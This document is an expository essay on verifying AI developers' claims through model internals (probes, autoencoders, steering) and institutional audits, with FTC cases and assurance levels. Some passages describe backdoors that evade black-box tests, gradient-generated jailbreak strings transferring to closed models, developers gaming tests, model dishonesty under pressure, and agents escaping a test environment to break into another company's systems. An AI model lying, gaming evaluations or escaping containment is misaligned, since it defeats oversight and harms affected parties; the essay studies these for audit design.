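# Verifying Claims About AI Systems: Evidence from Model Internals and from Institutional Audits

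## What is being verified, and the two ways of verifying it

Companies that build AI systems make claims about them, for example that a system resists attack, does not lie, or learned only from licensed data. Verification means finding out whether such a claim is true. An examiner inside or outside the company can inspect the model itself, which is the large set of learned numbers that turns an input into an output. Alternatively, an outside body can carry out an institutional audit, which tests the system and examines the records, staff and procedures of the organisation behind it.

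Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues that grew out of a 2019 workshop. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of checking whether anyone followed them. The report called on developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. It focused mostly on claims that evidence can make more or less likely, and much less on claims that can be proved. It sorted the means of checking into institutions, software and hardware, with third-party auditing under institutions and interpretability under software. Interpretability is the family of methods that explain or predict a model's behaviour from its internals, and the report warned that a misleadingly clear explanation could create unjustified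 trust. In *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US government agency NTIA endorsed independent evaluation as a way to verify claims about AI systems. In January 2026 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposed that outside auditors get deep access to non-public information at the companies closest to the state of the art and report their findings with graded assurance levels.

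### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website. The firm that built the assistant promises that it will never recommend more than the maximum dose of a painkiller, even to a customer who misspells the drug's name or pretends to be a doctor. This is a claim of robustness, meaning that the outputs stay acceptable when the inputs are altered or hostile. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, defines robustness more broadly, as maintaining performance across varied circumstances, including uses that nobody planned for. But good results on misspellings are little evidence that the assistant will respond safely to a customer pretending to be a doctor. The 2020 report lists robustness to natural shifts in the input separately from robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the system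 fail.

The firm may add that the assistant does not lie, meaning that it does not assert what it internally represents as false. This claim is false if the assistant internally represents a cough syrup as unsuitable for small children but tells a parent that the syrup is fine. If the assistant is simply wrong about the syrup, the mistake may be dangerous, but it does not make the honesty claim false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made so that the listener will accept it, and inaccuracy as a belief that differs from the facts. Across 27 models from early 2025 or earlier, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

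"Belief" is hard to define for an AI system. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), interpretability can sometimes determine what a system assesses as true, and where it cannot, honesty has no operational definition. Ren and colleagues treat a model's consistent answers, given when it is not pressured to lie, as its beliefs. This is a sensible proxy, but it still consists of outputs, so a model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would pass as honest, whatever its internals represented.

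A provenance claim states which data or earlier model a system came from. The firm might state that the assistant learned from licensed drug leaflets and never from customers' prescriptions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, address the simplest question about earlier models, which is whether one model derives from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to identify all of a model's relatives at once, with a chosen level of confidence that none is missing, which suits models with several ancestors. Unlike robustness and honesty, which are properties of the system as it runs today, provenance is about the system's history. A finished model carries only traces of that history, so the developer's files may hold better evidence than the model does.

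### Inside the model

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights as it processes an input. Each layer produces a new list of activations, often thousands of entries long, for every word or piece of a word. The weights and activations together are the model's internals.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, supply the usual terms for how much of a system an examiner can access. An examiner with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which measure how the output would change if each of these numbers changed slightly) and the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals. Casper and colleagues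 classify access to documents, source code and training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access. Usage has not settled, however. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes training data in white-box access, so when an examiner reports having had "white-box access", readers cannot tell from the term alone whether it covered the data.

Raw activations are hard to interpret because each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024). Anthropic's best-known example, the Golden Gate Bridge, illustrates how three common tools address this problem.

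A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. To build one for the bridge, an examiner collects texts that mention it and texts that do not, runs both through the model and records the activations. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a simple next step, which is to subtract the average activation of one group from the average of the other. In a model with only two activations, the bridge texts might average (3, 1) and the other texts (1, 1), so the difference would be (2, 0). If a new sentence produces (2.5, 4), multiplying this by the difference entry by entry and adding the results gives a score of 5. That is higher than 4, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, so the probe classes the sentence as being about the bridge.

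The recipe needs labelled examples, and flaws in those examples can carry over to the probe. If every bridge text also mentions San Francisco, the probe may detect San Francisco instead of the bridge. Marks and Tegmark ran into this problem when probing for truth. In their data, the direction that separated true from false statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was sometimes quite different from the direction that separated true from false negations of those statements. One possible reason is that a probe trained only on the plain statements picks up how closely two names are associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. Adding "not" reverses the truth of a sentence without changing that association.

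A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second, wider network that rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from those few. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write its training objective as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where x is the original activation list, x̂ the rebuilt one, z the list of features, and ‖z‖₀ the number of features that are not zero. The constant λ sets how heavily training penalises each active feature. They describe the result as a set of linear probes without known labels, which is a helpful way to think of it. Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet in this way, and one of them turned out to be active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese and Russian, among other languages, and on a picture of it. Nobody had asked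 for a bridge feature. The price is that somebody must work out afterwards what each feature stands for, and Anthropic acknowledged that its features covered only a small part of the concepts the model had learned.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. With an autoencoder, the examiner fixes one feature at a chosen value α. In Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure, which adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, the new activation works out as

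x + (α − z_f) · d_f

with z_f the feature's ordinary value and d_f its direction. In the two-number model, let the bridge feature have direction (1, 0) and ordinary value 2. Fixing it at 10 moves (2.5, 4) to (10.5, 4), and the probe's score jumps from 5 to 21. When Anthropic turned up the real feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

Steering matters for verification because a probe establishes only a correlation, and the model may contain information that it doesn't use. In a related test, Marks and Tegmark had a model classify the sentence about Chicago and Canada as true or false, but replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto, which is true. At certain positions the swap pushed the model's output towards "true", so those activations influenced the output. Even this kind of evidence doesn't establish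 how a model ordinarily behaves. Anthropic also found a feature for sycophantic praise, and cautioned that its presence meant Claude could flatter users, not that it would.

Researchers dispute how well autoencoders do any of this. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Simple differences of averages were among the best at detecting concepts, plain prompting was the best way to steer, and autoencoders were not competitive at either. Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the autoencoder features had been poorly labelled. When they used labelled data to match features to concepts and tuned the steering strength for each feature, steering came close to a standard fine-tuning method but still fell short of prompting. A probe therefore seems the better first choice for an examiner who already knows what to look for and has examples of it.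 The autoencoder's advantage is that it can find things nobody thought to label.

Developers nonetheless use these tools on current systems. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports trying autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. The labels are still debatable. In a note on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Peiris (2026) pointed out that the card's "emotion vectors" might track functional emotions that drive the model's behaviour or might instead reflect a richer representation of the situation, and that the published results fit both readings.

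### Scoring a detector

A probe returns a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score raises an alarm. As an invented example, suppose the examiners of the pharmacy assistant have 1,000 of its answers and already know which 50 are lies.

| Probe score | Lies | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 19 |
| Medium | 10 | 76 |
| Low | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

If medium and high scores both raise an alarm, the probe catches 40 of the 50 lies but also flags 95 of the 950 honest answers. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a detector flags, is therefore 95/950, or 10%. If only high scores raise an alarm, that rate falls to 2%, but the probe misses 20 lies instead of 10.

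AUROC summarizes performance across all cut-offs in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The table gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of a lie and an honest answer. The lie scores higher in 36,480 pairs and ties in 9,880, so the AUROC is (36,480 + 4,940) / 47,500, or about 0.87.

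That respectable-looking figure can mislead. With the lower cut-off, 95 of the 135 alarms are false. If lies were ten times rarer, with 5 of them among the same 950 honest answers, the probe would catch 4 and still raise 95 false alarms, but the AUROC and the false positive rate would not change. Readers therefore need to know the cut-off in use and roughly how common the behaviour is.

### Examining the organisation

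*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually of whether something complies with standards fixed in advance. Companies also audit themselves, but the paper notes that outsiders put little trust in these internal audits, partly because the results are rarely shared outside the company.

An outside auditor will usually test the model, but much of the work is examining how the developer operates. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists what an auditor might ask for, including board minutes, incident reports, approval emails, logs of how much computing power each training run used, and interviews with staff, from senior executives to the people in charge of a single process. Auditors can also follow a procedure from start to finish to see how it works in practice. For example, an auditor may learn from interviews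 that a safety review required by written policy before each release usually takes place the week after.

Security belongs on the list because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without any of the public product's safeguards. A company may protect that product well, with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the stored weights comparatively exposed. Even thorough tests of the public product would not reveal that exposure.

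Inspection and audit therefore address different questions. Inspection examines how the model computes, such as whether the pharmacy assistant represents the syrup as unsuitable when recommending it. The pharmacy cannot use a probe to find out whether the firm ran its honesty test five times and reported the best run, or replaced the model a week later. An audit is needed to establish such facts, which affect whether a named organisation's statement about its system should be relied on. But auditors will not learn from minutes and interviews about a problem in the activations that nobody at the firm has looked for.

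Both ways of verifying claims use black-box testing. Casper and colleagues think it is insufficient by itself, but they show that test sets and hand-written attacks can be used at every level of access to the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being examined. For example, an auditor might send the pharmacy assistant several hundred questions about doses. Ren and colleagues also use black-box testing to test honesty. They pressure a model to make a false statement, ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and compare the answers. Interpretability researchers depend on outputs too. Anthropic had to ask Claude a question and read the reply to learn what turning up the bridge feature had done.

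## Stating the claim so that evidence can refute it

No test can refute the claim "our model is robust", because the firm making it can always reply that it meant another kind of robustness. An examiner needs a claim that specifies in advance which finding would refute it. The advertising of two American companies shows that adding a number is not enough.

### Two advertised figures

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for judging whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, challenged that claim in its August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. According to the complaint, students in Norway, not Workado, had built the model inside the tool. They trained it for an undergraduate thesis on equal numbers of research abstracts by people and by ChatGPT, and published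 their test results. The 98.3% figure came from academic text, but Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose, and never tested it on such material.

The students' own results for non-academic text were much worse. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Accuracy counts correct verdicts on both kinds of text, while the 53.2% covers only AI writing. When the FTC announced the case, it likened the tool to a coin toss. This understated the tool's 74.5% accuracy, since a coin toss would be right only about half the time. The advertised figure was still far too high for the tool's actual use, but a student who fears a wrongful accusation needs the false positive rate, which neither accuracy nor the share of AI texts identified measures.

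Pieces Technologies, a Texas firm whose AI summarises hospital patients' records, advertised very low rates of hallucination, meaning incorrect or misleading output. According to Healthcare Dive, the company put its rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital needs to know what "critical" and "severe" mean and who counts the errors.

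Establishing rates this low also requires checking many summaries. If a share p of summaries contains a severe error, the chance of finding none in n randomly drawn summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes about 3/p summaries. For a rate of one in 100,000, that means about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, all checked by someone able to recognise one. When Pieces Technologies announced its millionth summary, it said it was on track for less than one severe error per million. Even a first million with no severe errors would have been weak evidence for that, because a system averaging exactly one per million would produce none in a million summaries 37% of the time.

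In September 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces, a company that had been receiving patient data from four major Texas hospitals, after alleging that its accuracy claims were false, misleading or deceptive. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), for five years Pieces must either define any metric it advertises and explain how it is calculated, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it had done nothing wrong and that its stated rate was accurate.

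### What the law asks of an advertised claim

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the figures. Under the general rule in the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis, consisting of "competent and reliable evidence", before making an objective claim about a product. The better-known "competent and reliable scientific evidence" is a stricter standard for health and safety claims. It requires that qualified people carried out and evaluated the work objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since older FTC guidance, Fair's *Substantiation*, also applied the scientific standard to product efficacy.

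The Workado case involved the general standard. A promise that a pharmacy assistant will never recommend an overdose is a safety claim, so its maker should expect the stricter standard. Selling to a pharmacy chain instead of the public wouldn't change this, because the same requirements cover claims made to businesses, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026). It is less clear what counts as adequate evidence of an AI system's performance. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), expected such evidence to include information about both testing and training.

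This rule puts the burden of proof on the advertiser, so a firm that correctly guesses its accuracy without evidence still breaks it. The final order, which the FTC approved 3-0, bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detection products work unless it has evidence for them when it makes them. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that this evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must also post a description of the evidence within a day of making a claim, and the order generally runs for 20 years.

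Neither settlement appears to have changed since. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a different order, against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, after the White House had directed it to review all its orders for undue burdens on AI innovation, as Inside Privacy reported in *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. That case rested largely on what Rytr's customers might do with the tool, whereas Workado's rested on what the company said about its own product. Mufarrige (2026), director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, drew a similar distinction in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, where he defended the Rytr reversal and cited Workado with approval. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI marketing service.

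Pieces said that the Texas attorney general could rescind its agreement on request after one year, but there is no public sign that he has done so. Smarter Technologies has since bought Pieces and used its technology in a new product, SmarterNotes, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

### Three claims rewritten

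A testable claim specifies the version of the system, its use, the population of inputs, the threshold, the period of validity and the finding that would refute it. Workado's advertisement had a threshold but the wrong population of inputs. The version must cover more than the model because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an unchanged model can behave differently when a developer relaxes a filter, adds a tool or edits the standing instructions. They call this problem configuration drift.

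For the pharmacy assistant, "our model is robust" might become:

> Version 3.2 of the assistant, with the instructions, filters and drug database in use on 1 December 2026, answers adults' questions in English about non-prescription painkillers. When a customer misspells the drug's name, it recommends more than the leaflet's maximum dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Ten testers who see only the chat window and may pose as doctors cannot obtain such a recommendation in 40 hours each. The claim holds for six months, or until the firm changes any of these components. The claim is refuted if the assistant recommends an overdose in reply to ten or more of 5,000 questions with misspelled drug names, drawn at random from the shop's chat logs, or if the testers obtain one such recommendation.

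The claim is worded differently for misspellings and attacks because only misspellings have a natural population to sample from. The success rate of attacks depends on who chooses them, so for attacks the claim specifies the attackers' effort and access.

If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the examiner would expect five overdose recommendations in 5,000 replies and would see ten or more only about 3% of the time, which is why ten is the cut-off. The examiner would see one or none about 4% of the time, so a result that low is good evidence that the true rate is below the threshold. A count from two to nine doesn't settle whether the rate is above or below the threshold. The firm and the examiner should agree on these cut-offs before the test, because afterwards each will be tempted to choose cut-offs that suit it.

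"Our model is honest" needs more surgery, because somebody must decide what counts as the assistant's belief. The version below borrows the method of Ren and colleagues, who compared answers given under pressure with answers to neutral questions:

> Version 3.2, as configured on 1 December 2026, contradicts its own settled answer in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations where a customer asks whether a non-prescription medicine suits a child, even if the shop has instructed it to promote the product. An answer is settled if the system gives it all three times an examiner asks the question neutrally, without that instruction. The claim holds for six months, or until the configuration changes. Sixteen or more contradictions in 1,000 conversations would refute it. The questions for these conversations must be drawn at random from those that have a settled answer and concern children's medicines the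 shop sells.

This promises much less than honesty, since a consistent lie would still pass. To cover consistent lies, the firm would have to add a claim about the model's internals, for example that a named probe, with a threshold fixed in advance, flags no more than a stated share of the answers. The firm should also report how many questions had no settled answer, because otherwise it could improve its score by making the assistant erratic.

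The difference between lying and being wrong may soon matter in law too. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC proposed in July 2026 to treat undisclosed steering of an AI system's answers as possible deception, while errors caused by the technology's limits would generally not raise the same concern. PYMNTS noted in *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* that the agency has no test that separates a deliberate error from an honest one. The FTC had not finalised the proposal after the comment period closed at the end of July.

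"We trained only on licensed data" contains the word "only", which sets the threshold at zero:

> The training of version 3.2, from the first stage of the base model to the last adjustment before release on 1 December 2026, used only documents on the list that the firm has given the examiner. Whoever carried out each stage held a written licence to use each document in that stage to train a commercial AI model. None of the documents is a customer's prescription. The claim covers this version permanently and no later version. A single training document that is missing from the list, or that lacked such a licence when it was used, would refute the claim.

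Many firms start from a base model that another company trained, so they could not honestly sign this and should limit the claim to the training they did themselves. Workado advertised that its detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the students who trained the model had used neither.

A single unlicensed document refutes the claim that every document is licensed, but no sample can prove it. If an examiner draws 3,000 documents at random from a list of ten million and finds a licence for every one, the unlicensed share is probably below 1 in 1,000. A share just under that would still mean nearly 10,000 unlicensed documents. The sample also provides no evidence about documents the firm left off the list.

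### How much confidence to require

The percentages in these calculations account only for bad luck in sampling, not for a developer who lends the examiner a more cautious version of the assistant or leaves documents off the list. According to Brundage and colleagues, how much effort to spend on ruling that out depends on the harm a wrong conclusion would do, the cost of the audit and the developer's incentive to cut corners. A pharmacy should therefore require more confidence about doses than about opening hours.

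Accountants have long graded how much confidence their conclusions deserve. In a review, which gives limited assurance, they mostly question managers and look for figures that don't fit together, then report that they found nothing to suggest a material error. In a full audit, which gives reasonable assurance, they test the underlying records and state a positive opinion that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because a full audit can still miss a well-hidden fraud.

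Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies at or near the state of the art. Auditors rely less on the company's word at each higher level.

| Level | Access | What auditors take on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; usually weeks | Most of the company's statements, including those about training | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
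| AAL-2, moderate | Partial view of the internals; some training data and logs; staff interviews; months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All internals, training data, staff and processes; years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
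| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware and unannounced inspections; continuous | That nobody has an unknown way round the checks or the cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assume large investments starting soon. The cost estimates, which the proposal calls very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the levels above AAL-2. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

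The paper describes AAL-4 as "treaty-grade", a term from arms control. Countries that sign an arms treaty expect their rivals to cheat if they can, so inspectors need evidence that would hold up against a well-funded attempt to deceive them. For AI, this would involve several audit teams with no shared dependencies, rewards for whistleblowers, and hardware attestation, which is evidence from the chips themselves about what they ran. Auditors would also destroy sample chips to look for tampering. AAL-4 audits could check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China on baseline safety standards.

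Different claims need different levels of audit. Auditors at AAL-1 could run the whole painkiller test, since it needs only questions and answers, though they would largely have to trust the firm that the tested version was the one on sale. Auditors cannot verify the claim about licensed data below AAL-3, because at the two lower levels they could miss an undisclosed training run. Each level also combines duration, access and breadth, so an examiner who spent two weeks with full access to the assistant's weights, testing only its honesty, would not fit any row of the table. Readers therefore need to know what the auditors did for each claim, as well as the level of the audit.

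### A verdict or a grade

The best argument for audits that answer yes or no is that the pharmacy has to decide whether to install the assistant. A plain "no" is also harder for a company to obscure in its marketing than a graded report. For example, "independently assessed at AAL-1" may sound like a pass to a customer even if the auditors found serious faults.

Those who favour grades can answer that two identical verdicts may rest on very different work. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1 resembles that of an accountant's review, in that it reports that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of a dangerous ability. Their sample for AAL-2 is a positive statement that the auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. A reader given only a "yes" for each would miss most of the difference between them.

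Much of the disagreement goes away once the grade applies to the auditors' confidence and not to the system. As Brundage and colleagues note, an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Auditors can then give a verdict on each claim and report how much they took on trust. The verdict also needs a third option, "unproven". If the painkiller test produces six overdose recommendations, for example, both "yes" and "no" would overstate the evidence. A buyer who places the burden of proof on the seller, as the FTC does, can treat "unproven" as "no".

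A bare "yes" is riskiest when it replaces an explanation. Under the Texas agreement, Pieces does not have to publish the definition and method behind a metric if an independent auditor's findings support the claim. A hospital that received only the auditor's approval would not know what counted as a "severe" hallucination and could not check the figure against its own patients' records.

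## Deciding how much access the examiner needs

How much access an examiner needs depends on the claim. An examiner with too little access can't test the claim, and one who demands too much may spend months negotiating for it.

### What an examiner can ask for

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to examine it. The scheme was designed for evaluating dangerous capabilities, but it also fits other claims.

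Black-box access can go well beyond the public product. The firm could let the examiner switch off the assistant's filters, question a version that never learned to refuse harmful requests, or read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Grey-box access might add the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. The boundary between grey-box and white-box access isn't sharp. Charnock and colleagues count further training on the examiner's own data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues count it as white-box.

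Access to word probabilities alone can save an examiner a lot of testing. Suppose the assistant must answer yes or no when a customer asks whether a double dose is safe, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.002. An examiner who sees only the answers needs about 1,500 attempts (3/0.002) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one "yes". An examiner who sees the probabilities can read 0.002 from one query. The saving is smaller for longer replies, because the assistant could word the same bad advice in many ways.

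Information about the model covers its training data, the set-up of the deployed system, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. A developer can disclose more or less of each. For example, it might only name the sources it excluded from the training data, or it might let the examiner search the data. Casper and colleagues also count technical help from the developer's staff as a form of access. Training a large model further usually depends on settings that engineers took weeks or months to find, so an examiner without their code and advice might miss a fault because the training went badly.

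Time is often the scarcest of the three. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A long examination also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before releasing it.

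Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. These levels describe what an examiner receives, whereas the AALs of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence a conclusion deserves. Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 clearly feasible for the leading developers. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

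### Why outputs may not be enough

Black-box testing can prove that a model has a fault but not that it has none, because a language model accepts too many possible inputs to test and examiners must guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes black-box testing unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. An assistant that recommended triple doses only when a message contained a certain string of characters would almost certainly pass the painkiller test. A developer that knew the test questions could also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

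With white-box access, an examiner can compute gradients, which show which small changes to an input would most increase the chance of a harmful output. An attack program can use them to improve its attempts step by step. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began with researchers using the gradients of openly available models to generate strings that look like gibberish to people. The same strings worked on the closed models. An examiner with white-box access can also attack the activations directly, or train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

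Casper and colleagues also think internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adapt its answers this way. This is better evidence than a set of answers without flattery, but a classifier can also fail because it is too simple or was trained on poor examples.

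The argument for white-box access does not make black-box testing obsolete. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that attacks written or guided by people are among the most effective against language models, and that white-box access is necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit. They show that greater access allows more methods, but they do not measure how much it improves an audit.

### Trade secrets, privacy and theft

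Developers have several reasons for refusing access. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the weights of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that rivals could profit from details of a model's design. Even grey-box access can reveal some of these details, since an outsider can use word probabilities to work out how long a model's lists of activations are. Training data may contain personal information that the developer has no right to share, and details of the safeguards could help an attacker bypass them.

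People can also leak secrets. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that outside evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals.

These concerns are genuine, but developers also have other reasons for secrecy. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may hide its training data to protect itself from copyright claims. Casper and colleagues add that deeper access could expose poor performance and lead to legal liability. A source told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies treat as crucial intellectual property. When a developer refuses access, an examiner should therefore ask which secret it is protecting and whether some precaution would protect that secret equally well.

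One precaution is a restricted interface. The examiner sends instructions to the developer's servers and receives the results, while the weights stay on the servers. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the examiner can run any white-box method. In one proposed design, the examiner develops tests on a mock model with mock data, then submits them to run on the real model and data. The interface can still reveal weights, however. If it returned an activation of 2 and the product of that activation and a weight, 6, the examiner could divide 6 by 2 to find that the weight is 3. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem.

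A secure room on the developer's premises gives the examiner more freedom. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything the examiner opens, and escorts. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which already apply to financial auditors, can cover what examiners remember after they leave. Casper and colleagues argue that developers may face a greater risk from their own employees, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

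### The examiner's secrets

Most of these precautions protect the developer at the examiner's expense. If the test runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions and later train the model to answer them. Bucknall and colleagues call the resulting conflict a mutual privacy problem. In slightly simplified notation, let P_D be what the developer wants to keep private and R_E what the examiner requires from the developer. P_E and R_D are the same things with the roles reversed. The problem arises when both overlaps contain something:

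P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

For the pharmacy assistant, the first overlap might contain the activations. The second might contain the examiner's queries, because the firm wants to watch them to make sure the examiner stays within the agreed limits.

Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the danger with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. Outside the test, the software let the emission controls underperform. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, since the developer usually knows when outsiders are testing its system and controls that system throughout.

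If both sides trusted a neutral intermediary, it could see their secrets and pass on only what each side needs. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic way to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data behind it. The versions that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect the model but assume that its owner can see the whole audit. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip, come closest to protecting both sides. But in an early demonstration, they could run only benchmark tests, and the evaluator learned the model's architecture.

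There is also a case for letting the developer watch. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could gain much of this benefit from deeper access and more information, without giving up their independence. The painkiller test partly avoids the conflict. The examiner picks questions at random from the shop's chat logs, so they can explain the method openly and pick new questions for each test. Attack prompts that took weeks to write are harder to replace once the developer has seen them.

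### What more access buys

In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (25 November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho cite this case to show that auditors' powers are still unsettled. They measure what auditors gain from more access and whether other resources can replace it.

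Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's outputs. Higher levels added hidden layers, which are the steps of computation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. Data was the number of queries or transcripts. Compute was the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit, and didn't include the compute used to run the model under test. For each combination, they trained probes in 64 runs with different random choices and scored them on cases kept out of training. They then drew lines through combinations with equal scores, like contours on a map. If a line connects high access and few queries with low access and many queries, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

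**Estimating a fairness gap.** The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

where f(x) is the prediction for input x, A marks the group and E means the average. A hiring model that accepted 60% of one group and 45% of the other would have a gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with five numbers as the input, and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but extra access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

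This is expected, because the formula contains only outputs. The benefit of compute may be partly specific to this method, since an auditor could also estimate the gap without training a network, by subtracting one group's average from the other's.

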